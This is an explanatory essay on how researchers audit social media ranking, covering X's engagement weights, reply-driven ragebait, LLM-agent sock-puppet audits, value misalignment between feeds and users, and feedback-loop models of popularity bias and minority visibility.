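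But the groups still affected each other, because people with the chronological feed saw posts that people with the algorithmic feed had found and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small. The chronological group also still got algorithmic search results, notifications and follow suggestions, so the experiment didn't show what Twitter would be like without algorithms. An experiment on a small share of users also can't capture how ranking changes what everybody posts, a limitation that Milli and colleagues see in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram too. Companies also decide which experiments take place and whether anyone can publish the results.

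A browser extension lets researchers audit a feed without the company's cooperation. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Their extension temporarily hid each person's algorithmic feed behind an overlay and recorded its first ten posts, while the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two feeds for the same person at the same moment holds her traits, history and follows constant.

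The main weakness is that volunteers differ from other users. In this study, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the data and matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Matching balances the sample politically, but it doesn't remove other differences between people who install research software and those who don't.

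Donated browsing data can cover far more people and longer periods. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had 15 months of desktop browsing records from 87,988 people. They point out that such records, like the clicks in Park's news app, don't include recommendations that people ignored.

Sock puppets, accounts that researchers run to see what a platform shows a given kind of user, have nearly the reverse problem. They can record every recommendation, but their behaviour is artificial. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* ran 100 TikTok accounts that watched only videos on set topics. If a bot that always clicks the top recommendation ends up watching extreme videos, the recommender isn't necessarily to blame, because a similar user who ignored all recommendations might have watched equally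 extreme videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from that history, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always playing the top suggestion. The researchers treat the difference between what the person watched and what a rule-based bot watched as the user's own preference. This is a clear improvement on either method alone, but some of what the study counts as preference may be YouTube's earlier influence, because the real person also saw recommendations when choosing those videos.

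### Traits and behaviour move together

None of these comparisons shows whether a platform treats people differently because of their sex, age or location. Suppose science posts make up 30% of men's feeds and 20% of women's. The platform may be responding to sex, or men may click on more science posts, or both. If an account with a woman's name and a typical man's clicks would get 28%, two percentage points of the gap come from the name and eight from the behaviour. Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't separate the two effects, because researchers can't change a volunteer's sex while keeping the same click history.

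The same problem arises when comparing groups of sources. Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than others in Twitter's algorithmic feed. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for how the accounts posted, whether they were verified, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, replied to or reposted them. This suggests that the algorithm was not promoting accounts for their political views themselves. But if Musk engaged mostly with one side, controlling for his engagement may hide part of the effect, just as controlling for occupation can hide part of a pay gap.

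Morosini and colleagues separate traits from behaviour by running accounts that follow the same rules of behaviour but display different traits. Their estimand, the quantity they want to measure, is

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, S is the trait that the platform can see, and π is the behaviour policy, the rule that determines the reaction to each post. E is the average over many possible runs. An audit could hold π fixed and compare a displayed age of 55 (s₁) with a displayed age of 25 (s₀). An ordinary audit compares older and younger people who also behave differently, so both S and π change.

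Accounts that follow the same click policy can still click on different posts. If X shows the "older" account more political posts, the policy may lead that account to open more of them, and X may then show it even more. The estimand includes this feedback, which is sensible because real users would experience it too.

### How the AI agents worked

Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas with demographic details based on US census data and political outlooks from a typology by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to select whether each persona would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, just after polls opened in the US presidential election, to 28 November, with four ten-minute sessions a day on each of X's two feeds.

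For each persona, the plan was to have 80 accounts in four equal groups. One group displayed the persona's own traits and each of the others changed one of them:

- **Age:** the birth date entered at registration.
- **Sex:** the display name, since X didn't ask for sex directly.
- **Location:** the internet address, which the researchers routed through a chosen US state.

GPT-4o received the persona's original description in every group, so it played the same persona whatever the account displayed. Profile pictures showed landscapes and other non-human subjects to avoid giving further clues.

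Only 826 of the planned 1,120 accounts passed X's verification. Changing the displayed traits had little effect on average across all personas, although the responses varied between personas. The study also found that right-leaning posts were more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

A small average effect doesn't necessarily mean that X ignores these traits. X may not have inferred sex from a name. One persona's old and new locations were both in California, and since the researchers controlled addresses only by state, X may not have detected the move.

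The outcome measure could also hide an effect. Before the experiment, each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. If X suggested more political accounts to users with men's names, both of their feeds would become more political. Suppose the political share rose from 40% to 50% in the algorithmic feed and from 35% to 45% in the chronological one. The difference between the feeds would still be five points. Since the study measures a trait's effect on that difference, the results would not show that X had treated users differently by sex. Comparing the two groups' algorithmic feeds directly would show it.

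### Do a language model's clicks resemble a person's?

A simple script could also hold behaviour fixed, for example by liking every third post, but a language model can react to what a post says, as a conservative pensioner or a progressive student might. This only helps if its reactions are reasonably lifelike, and the action logs give some reason for doubt. The agents opened the replies to 57% of posts, whereas few people read the replies to more than half of the posts they scroll past. They ignored 37% of posts, liked 6%, and followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. They were instructed to react to at least one post in five, but they reacted to about 63%.

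The agents also differed from people in other ways. GPT-4o judged each post without any memory of earlier ones, so an agent couldn't get bored of a subject. The time an agent spent on a post depended on how long the model took to answer, which could matter because Twitter's 2023 algorithm, as Milli and colleagues describe it, used time spent on a post as one of its signals. All of the accounts were new, and X may rely more on displayed traits when an account has little history.

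Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well GPT-4o simulates people, but argue that their method requires only the same policy in every group and behaviour realistic enough to trigger personalisation. If GPT-4o's behaviour adds five percentage points to the political share of every account's feed, for example, comparing accounts with men's and women's names removes the error.

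This argument works only if the error is the same in both groups. X might respond to an account's displayed sex only when the account opens many political threads. An agent that opens too many would then show an effect that most people never experience. This is a real possibility, because the variation between personas suggests that X's response to a trait depends on the other information it has about the account. The argument also doesn't cover the comparison between the two feeds, where Morosini and colleagues accept that the model's behavior may change how much amplification they find.

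Researchers could check this by showing the same posts to the agents and to people who match the personas, and comparing their reactions. Without that comparison, the method is better for detecting whether a platform responds to a trait than for estimating how much that response changes an ordinary person's feed.

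## Ranking by predicted engagement

Ranking posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, as X does, can give groups very unequal exposure even if the software has no information about which group a post or a viewer belongs to. For a given viewer, a post's score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight that the platform puts on it.

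Suppose a system counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10, and has to rank two posts, one that the viewer would welcome and one that would infuriate her.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15 |
| Infuriating | 3% | 2% | 0.03 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.23 |

If 1,000 similar people see each post, the welcome post gets about 105 reactions and the infuriating one about 50. The infuriating post still ranks first because more of its reactions are replies, and it would do so under any weighting that counts a reply as more than about 4.7 likes.

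### Group gaps without group labels

Suppose that two groups of accounts, A and B, publish 100 posts each. Group A publishes 70 welcome posts and 30 infuriating ones, and group B's are the reverse. A feed that shows the 100 highest-scoring posts will show all the infuriating ones, 30 from A and 70 from B. Group B gets 70% of the exposure with half of the posts. The score doesn't use group labels, so deleting them from the platform's data would not change this result.

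The same rule can rank posts differently for different groups of users, because the predictions depend on the viewer. If older users reply to 0.4% of infuriating posts, such a post scores 0.07 for them and the welcome post ranks first. If younger users reply to 2%, they see the opposite order, although neither group asked for a different feed.

Something like this may have happened to news organisations on Twitter. Efstratiou and colleagues analysed feeds from February 2023 and linked right-leaning accounts' extra visibility to how they posted and to Elon Musk's attention. They also listed the ten accounts that reached the most participants. In the chronological feeds, six of the ten were news organisations, including *The New York Times*, the Associated Press and Fox News. In the algorithmic feeds, none were, and most of the new names were commentators and entertainment accounts. A ranker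 could cause this change by predicting that sober headlines will draw fewer reactions, without identifying which accounts are news organisations. The study can't confirm this explanation because it compared feeds without access to the ranker's scores.

Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the algorithmic ones. Engagement alone may not explain the difference. According to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, earlier versions of the code favored Musk's posts. The institute argues that the newer version has no such rule and that a right-wing slant now enters through training, because populist accounts provoke more reactions. This is plausible, but the published weights aren't enough to confirm it, since they don't show which posts the model predicts people will react to.

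### The weights in X's code

X released a large update to its ranking code in August 2026, which also includes the filters for problematic content, as Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reported. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent, AI-assisted reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, has tracked later changes, also with an AI model's help. These are some of the August weights:

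| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing time | 0.004 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply was therefore worth ten likes, as in the example above. Under the weights from 2023 it was worth 27.

The weight for reports multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post. It doesn't apply to reports that other people have already made, so some users were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR notes that, according to the code, the weights differ in size because rare reactions have tiny probabilities, which would hardly affect the score without larger weights.

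The negative weights can easily reverse the ranking. With X's August weights for likes and replies, the welcome post scores 0.075 and the infuriating one 0.115. If the viewer is 0.1 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on the infuriating post, that post loses 0.043 and drops to second place. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 version because it lets users teach the algorithm what they don't want. Between August and early December 2026, X strengthened the "not interested" weight from −43.2 to −55.72. But a strong weight helps only if the model predicts that annoyed readers will tap the button, and many may argue instead.

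Further rules change the score after the sum. An author's second post in the ranking keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for later ones. This stops one account from filling the feed, but it also lowers the scores of a newspaper with thirty articles a day more than those of a commentator with one post. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around sixteenth place. In August an account counted as small if it had fewer than 1,000 followers, while Mick puts the December limit at 50,000. Neither rule explicitly uses social or political groups, but both could shift exposure between groups that differ in size or in how often they post.

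### Is a reply a sign of quality?

Replies take more effort than likes, so X has an obvious reason to value them. The September 2026 analysis *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* accepts this reasoning but objects that a weighted sum lets one kind of reaction make up for the lack of another. In the example with weights of 1 for likes and 10 for replies, a post with a 24% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.24, higher than the other two posts.

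How a ranking formula counts reactions matters when source groups attract different kinds. One study of posts about the 2024 US election compared posts linking to low-credibility websites with posts linking to mainstream news that had drawn equal total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes for the low-credibility posts and 46.4% for the mainstream ones. A formula that lets likes and reposts make up for fewer replies therefore helps the low-credibility group, even if it uses no credibility labels.

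The researchers rebuilt the 2023 ranking and simulated 2,083 other sets of weights. About 74% of them widened the gap in favour of low-credibility posts, and X's 2026 weights left it statistically unchanged. A threshold worked better. It scales down a post's whole score if the post has too few predicted replies and quotes, and at stricter settings it cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%.

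On the real platform, these posts received on average about a third as many views as the mainstream posts, so their "advantage" is relative to the views a different formula would give them. The 8% comes from a simulation that did not retrain the ranker as users' behaviour changed.

A bigger difficulty is that using the threshold means assuming replies are thoughtful. The infuriating post has four times as many predicted replies as the welcome one, so a threshold on replies would increase its lead. A rule that holds back dubious links might therefore promote quarrels. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what people express in their replies, and two studies of real users provide evidence on this.

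### Posts that users don't want

Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking selected for users with what those users said about them. Relative to the chronological feed, the algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to a political out-group, meaning the side the post's author opposes. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about their own out-group. They also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

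This is direct evidence that a ranker can predict reactions well and still choose badly by users' own account. The evidence concerns political posts, so it doesn't show that the ranking also fails on posts about cooking or football. Replies are a plausible cause because of their weight in the ranking, but the feeds alone aren't enough to establish that.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at replies separately. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's algorithmic feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and a language model labelled the values expressed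 in posts.

The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to enter the algorithmic feed. They compared the resulting ranking of values with each person's own ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The algorithm's selection from those accounts went slightly the other way, with an average of −0.150. The results by party, along with those for participants' own reactions, were as follows:

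| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values that the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

The algorithm most strongly amplified posts about tradition, the security of society and conforming to rules, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that engagement may favour individualistic values. These results only partly fit that suggestion. Individualistic values as a whole were amplified slightly more, but tradition and conformity, which were among the most amplified, are not individualistic.

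A replication again found a clear difference between the parties, with a correlation of −0.199 for Democrats and a small positive one of 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence for a party gap therefore looks stronger than the evidence that X also works against Republicans' values.

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the gap. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts that offend their values, the system may learn to show them more of those posts, which then draw more replies. The researchers say their findings are consistent with this explanation but that future work must test it causally.

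I think this caution is justified. The data on participants' own reactions cover 961 reactions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the correlations for replies are based on only about 65 of them. The study also appears to use a single set of amplification figures, estimated from everyone's feeds together. In that case, a party gap can arise even if Democrats and Republicans reply in the same way. If the algorithm demotes posts about caring in everyone's feed, and Democrats rank caring higher than Republicans do, Democrats will appear worse served. The gap would still arise without the algorithm using party labels, but changing the reply weight for Democrats might not fix it.

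In the study, likes and reposts, which made up most of the reactions, matched people's values fairly well, and only Democrats' replies conflicted with their values. Some accounts overstate these results. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), for example, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

### X changes the reply predictor

In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the ranking no longer worked this way. He also said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. In July, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said had reduced ragebait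 by an order of magnitude.

An insider confirms that angry replies brought more infuriating posts, which supports part of the researchers' explanation but doesn't explain why Democrats fared worse. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might engage more often with posts they disagree with.

The published code shows how the change could work, although its numbers differ from Bier's description. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen times. The bonus applies only to original posts by people who follow the viewer and whom the viewer follows back. If the welcome post comes from such a friend and the infuriating one from a stranger, the welcome post can receive the bonus, while X multiplies the infuriating post's score by 0.75.

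| Post | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's welcome post | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Stranger's infuriating post | 0.086 | 0.086 |

The friend's post moves into first place, while the stranger's keeps its score. The change should therefore help people with few mutual followers less, because they have few or no friends' posts to rank above the stranger's. It would also raise the score of an infuriating post by a friend from 0.115 to 0.415.

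X has since begun to label posts written to attract replies. According to X's own description, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their ranking, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on. The feeds that Epstein and colleagues collected predate these changes, so their correlations may not describe X today. Bier's claim about ragebait doesn't show that the feed now matches users' values.

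### Hasty behaviour and the user's own group

Like replies, the choices people make while scrolling through a feed can skew a ranking, because people scroll quickly and quick decisions tend to be more prejudiced than considered ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argued in *Automating Automaticity* that an algorithm trained on hasty behaviour will learn a stronger preference for the user's own group than the user would endorse on reflection.

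They first tested this in a laboratory experiment, where more automatic choices led to more biased algorithms. They then audited two Facebook systems in the United States and India. The news feed learns from reactions that people make almost without thinking, whereas the "People You May Know" suggestions learn from usually more deliberate decisions about whom to befriend. The news feed was significantly more biased towards the user's own group than the friend suggestions were.

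Ranking can also turn a small bias into a large gap. Suppose a user has as many friends inside her own group as outside it, and on reflection would like 10% of the posts from each. While scrolling fast, she likes 10% of the posts from her own group and 8% of the others, which is a fifth less. A ranker that learns only these averages scores every post from her own group above every post from outside it. If the feed has room for only half of the posts, it shows none from her friends outside the group.

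The two Facebook systems differ in more than haste, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Someone may be happy to add a colleague of another religion as a friend but have little interest in that colleague's holiday photos. The laboratory results make haste a more convincing explanation, but the audits alone can't rule out that people want different things from the two systems.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

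The studies of feeds compare what people see but don't show whether it changes them. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a field experiment published in *Science*. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed. A language model flagged posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others.

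People who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. The shift was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people usually rate a group from 0 to 100. An expert reaction from Science Media Centre Spain calls this meaningful, since it roughly equals three years of ordinary change in American attitudes. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. People who saw more of the hostile posts also felt more anger and sadness.

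Because the researchers controlled the order of the posts, this experiment gives much better evidence about effects than a comparison of feeds. X also had no say in the design. But two degrees is a small change for one person, and the participants were paid volunteers who knew someone was altering their feeds, though not in which direction. The experiment also didn't compare X's ranking with a chronological feed. It shows that the position of hostile posts affects how people feel, but not how much of Americans' hostility X's usual ranking has caused.

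The users with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A system that ranks by engagement would therefore tend to move the hostile posts back up, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

### Does engagement reveal what people want?

The usual defence of ranking by predicted engagement is that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their words. Economists call what people choose their revealed preferences and what they say they want their stated preferences. Someone may say in a survey that she wants serious journalism, then read celebrity gossip every evening. Her survey answer takes little effort and may be an attempt to look good, whereas reading gossip takes up time she values. Platforms also record every user's reactions, but they can ask people about only a tiny fraction of posts.

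The evidence is consistent with part of this defence. On X, likes and reposts were in line with people's stated values, so a ranker that learned only from those might serve people reasonably well. In the experiment with hostile posts, people used X slightly less when those posts were ranked lower, and a defender can argue that they were getting less of what they wanted.

Replies are the weakest case, because they can express either interest or outrage and the formula counts both the same way. In Bier's account, the company itself treated the posts that angry replies brought in as a fault to repair. A defender of the formula could argue that people enjoy a fight and are embarrassed to admit it. That would explain why the users in Milli and colleagues' study did not say they wanted the political posts that the algorithm chose, but not why the company saw a fault.

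The Facebook comparison is harder to dismiss as a gap between what people say and what they do, because it compares two kinds of behaviour. If people simply preferred their own group, the bias should also appear when they choose friends. So engagement doesn't reflect a single set of preferences, and a platform that favours hasty reactions over deliberate ones has chosen which of a user's preferences to serve.

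According to *The Missing Link*, clicks also can't express a preference for qualities that users can't observe, such as whether an unfamiliar publisher checks its facts. A reader who would never knowingly choose an unreliable article may click on one because its headline looks like any other. The paper also notes that only 7% of what people see on Instagram and 17% of what they see on Facebook comes from friends or accounts they follow, so they are less able to correct the selection by choosing whom to follow.

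When Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' stated preferences, using their own ratings of posts, it contained less anger and hostility to the out-group but also fewer posts from that group. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become "value echo chambers", though he also speculated that many people would ask for variety if invited to think about it.

Ranking by engagement may show users more cross-partisan posts, but often ones that make them angry. A feed could pass a simple test of mixed viewpoints by showing Democrats the most provocative Republican posts and Republicans the most provocative Democratic ones. Ranking by stated preferences removes much of the provocation, but also some of the posts from the other side. A platform could set a minimum share for cross-partisan posts and use readers' ratings to choose among them, which would keep the mixture without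 rewarding outrage. Judging by the experiment with hostile posts, the platform would lose some engagement.

X appears to be looking for a better behavioural signal instead. In October 2026 Musk said that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Under the August weights, viewing time counted for little, since 125 seconds of it equalled one like predicted with certainty. Giving it more weight would probably help sources that publish long articles and hurt those whose posts take two seconds to read and like. It would also count people who read but never reply. However, people can read to the end because they are fascinated or because they are furious, so reading time has some of the same ambiguity as a reply.

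## Feedback loops between users, models and sources

Rankers learn from users' reactions, but users can react only to what an earlier ranking showed them. Each round of recommendations therefore shapes the data for the next. People use the term "feedback loop" for this process and for two others:

- Exposure creates the data a model learns from. An article that nobody saw has no clicks, so the model has no evidence that anyone would like it.
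- Exposure changes what users like and whom they follow. In a recent experiment on X, for example, users kept following accounts that the algorithmic feed had shown them.
- Exposure teaches sources what to produce. An editor who notices that angry headlines get more views may write more of them.

Each loop needs a different remedy. If the problem is missing data, the service can show neglected articles to a random sample of users to find out whether those users like them. If users' tastes have changed, better data will only confirm the change. If sources have changed what they publish, the change also reaches people who never open the algorithmic feed.

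### A model with two equally good groups

Suppose a news aggregator carries articles from two source groups, A and B, and readers like both equally. A starts with 55% of the exposure, perhaps because it joined a month earlier. Since the articles are equally good, each group's share of clicks equals its share of exposure. The aggregator then uses this week's clicks to set next week's exposure:

next share = s^a / (s^a + (1 − s)^a)

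Here s is A's current share, and the exponent a sets how strongly the rule favours the leading group. If a is 0, each group gets half the exposure whatever the value of s. If a is 1, exposure is proportional to clicks. As a rises above 1, the leading group's share of exposure approaches 100%.

| Exponent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
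| a = 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| a = 0.5 | 55% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.3% |

Each round raises the ratio between the two shares to the power a. With a = 2, the ratio grows from 55/45, or 1.22, to 1.49, 2.23, 4.98 and 24.8 over four rounds. If a is only slightly above 1, A's share still approaches 100%, but more slowly. With a = 1.1, A has 63% after ten rounds and 97% after thirty.

All three rows contain a feedback loop, but only the first leads to extreme imbalance between equally good groups, so a loop alone is not enough to cause it. The outcome also depends on how sharp the ranking rule is.

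Sorting by score puts the leading item first however small its lead, but lower places still get some exposure, which limits its advantage. If a list had only two places and A always came first, logarithmic position weights of 1 and 0.63 would give A 61% of the exposure, and the feedback loop could not raise that share. This limit is much weaker in a feed with thousands of candidates, because most of them never appear on screen.

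The proportional rule is stable only if the groups are equally appealing. Suppose both start with 50% of exposure, but readers are 10% more likely to click on A's articles. With a = 1, the ratio between the groups grows by 10% every round, and A has 72% of exposure after ten rounds and 95% after thirty. With a = 0.5, A's share settles at 52.4%, in proportion to its appeal.

Real clicks also involve luck. Mathematicians model this by adding balls to bins one at a time, where a bin's chance of getting the next ball is proportional to a power of the number it already has. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes the same three cases. If the exponent is above 1, one bin eventually gets all but a negligible fraction of the balls. If it is below 1, the shares even out. An exponent of exactly 1 gives the Pólya urn, in which the shares settle at a random split.

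Suppose an aggregator starts with 55 clicks for group A and 45 for group B, and each new click goes to a group with probability equal to its current share. A's final share will typically land within about five percentage points of 55%, and B will end up ahead about 16% of the time. If the starting counts are 11 and 9, the typical deviation is 11 points and B ends up ahead 32% of the time. Early luck therefore matters most for sources with little history. A stable 65:35 split doesn't prove that readers prefer the leader.

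### Popularity bias and the early simulations

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommenders to show a few popular items very often and most others hardly at all, even to users with little interest in popular items. Researchers have mostly used simulation to study how it develops, because platforms rarely share their data and few experiments last long enough.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, isolated the data loop by simulating 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user picked one item based on their preferences and the item's place in their list. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect faded. When they retrained the recommenders at every step, users' choices became more alike than they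 would have been with ideal recommendations, and users got no extra benefit. The choices of users who benefited less had generally moved closer to those of their nearest neighbours.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled changing tastes. Their simulation had one user and 100 items, five of which appeared at each step. Each time the user saw an item, her interest in it rose or fell slightly depending on whether she clicked. Of the five recommenders they tried, all but the random one soon narrowed to showing mostly the same five items.

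In the model, a little random exploration made a recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests narrow them faster, because it led it to the items whose appeal grew quickest. More randomness slowed the narrowing. The best remedies were continuous exploration and a steady supply of new items. A news aggregator has new articles every day, which should help, but the model's "items" can also be subjects or publishers, and their number hardly grows. The model probably exaggerates how far tastes narrow, because it lets interest in an item grow without limit, while real people get bored.

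Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, users accepted some recommendations, with a higher chance for those near the top, and the system retrained on the result. The average popularity of recommended films rose under all three recommenders. Mansoury and colleagues explain this with a short calculation:

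rise in average popularity = K × θ / (D + K)

D is the number of ratings in the data, K is the number that users add, and θ is how much more popular the recommended films are than those already in the data. If users add 100,000 ratings to 900,000, and recommended films have on average 200 more ratings than those already in the data, average popularity rises by 20 ratings. The argument assumes that θ stays positive in every round. If a recommender favoured obscure films, θ would be negative and the same loop would reduce popularity bias.

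More recent simulations have confirmed part of this. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the loop concentrated purchases on a small set of items under most recommenders. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening to simulate two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders. They also varied the adoption rate, the chance that a user chooses from the recommendations rather than independently.

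The results differed greatly between recommenders and between products. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items take nearly all sales. On the Amazon data, a recommender called SpectralCF raised the coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. For example, when the rate at which users followed SpectralCF's recommendations rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee increased by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Another recommender, ItemKNN, sent more purchases to niche items. On Last.fm, total concentration changed little.

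Concentration also grew more slowly over time on both datasets and seemed to approach a ceiling, which suggests that the feedback loop doesn't keep making it worse indefinitely. This fits the two-group model, where the outcome depends on the rule and doesn't have to be a monopoly. However, both datasets are old and small, and the simulated shoppers follow rules that the researchers chose.

### Why small user groups fare worse

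Feedback loops can also make a service worse for small groups of users. Recommenders are usually trained to reduce their average error, and a group with 5% of the users contributes little to that average. The group's members get poorer predictions, so more of them leave. The model then has even less data about the group, and its predictions for them get even worse.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write this as

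next users = current users × share who stay + new users

for each group, where fewer people stay if the group's error is higher. They show that even two groups of equal size may not stay equal. One of their examples works for a news app with a single setting that runs from −1 (only local news) to +1 (only national news). Half of the users want −1 and half want +1, and the error is the squared distance from what a user wants. The setting with the lowest average error is 0, which serves both groups equally badly.

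Suppose chance raises the share of national-news readers to 51%. The best average setting moves to 0.02, which cuts their error from 1 to 0.96 and raises the other group's to 1.04. If the share who stay is e^(−error), and equal numbers of each group join, national-news readers make up 51.1% in the next round. The gap grows by about a tenth per round at first, and eventually the app serves one group at the expense of the other. Whether this happens in general depends on how much improving one group's service harms the other, and on how strongly users react to errors. An app with a separate setting for each reader would avoid this problem, but it would still have to learn those settings from data.

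*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a similar example for recommenders. A simulated platform started with 496 users in one group and 504 in the other, and new users were more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The group that started with 504 ended up with 8.9% of users. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that, in a class of such models, the gap between groups reinforces itself when errors cause users to leave.

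Hashimoto and colleagues propose training on the examples with the highest errors instead of on the average, which protects small groups without requiring anyone to label them. They tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type, using tweets in African-American English and standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers typed tweets and reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the software. For African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The test is only partly a field result, because the workers copied assigned tweets and the researchers simulated users leaving over time. The method also cannot easily distinguish a badly served minority from spam or deliberately false data, since both produce high errors.

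Small groups can be disadvantaged even if no users leave. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, women were 28% of users and gave 25% of the ratings. Their profiles drifted further from their original tastes than men's did and moved towards those of the whole population, which men dominated. Part of this difference may arise because women started with fewer ratings, 144 each on average compared with 174 for men, so adding the same number of films would change a typical woman's profile more. The drift is also in the system's records and doesn't necessarily reflect a change in what women like.

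### How homophily affects a minority's visibility

On social networks, exposure also depends on who follows whom. Homophily, people's tendency to connect with others like themselves, can raise or lower a minority's visibility.

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, model a network that grows one person at a time. Newcomers prefer people who already have many links. They also give weight h to members of their own group and 1 − h to everyone else, so at h = 0.5 groups don't matter. Suppose a minority has 20% of the people and 20% of the links, and h is 0.8. A newcomer from the majority then links to the minority with probability

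(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 6%

A newcomer from the minority links to another minority member with a probability of 50%, because the majority's greater popularity cancels out her preference for her own group. Across newcomers from both groups, the minority receives about 15% of new links. Having fewer links makes its members less attractive to later newcomers, and its share falls to about 12%.

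Karimi and colleagues find that the minority's links grow most slowly at around this level of homophily. At h = 1, each group's members link only to each other, so the minority regains its fair share, 20% of links, but is invisible to everyone else.

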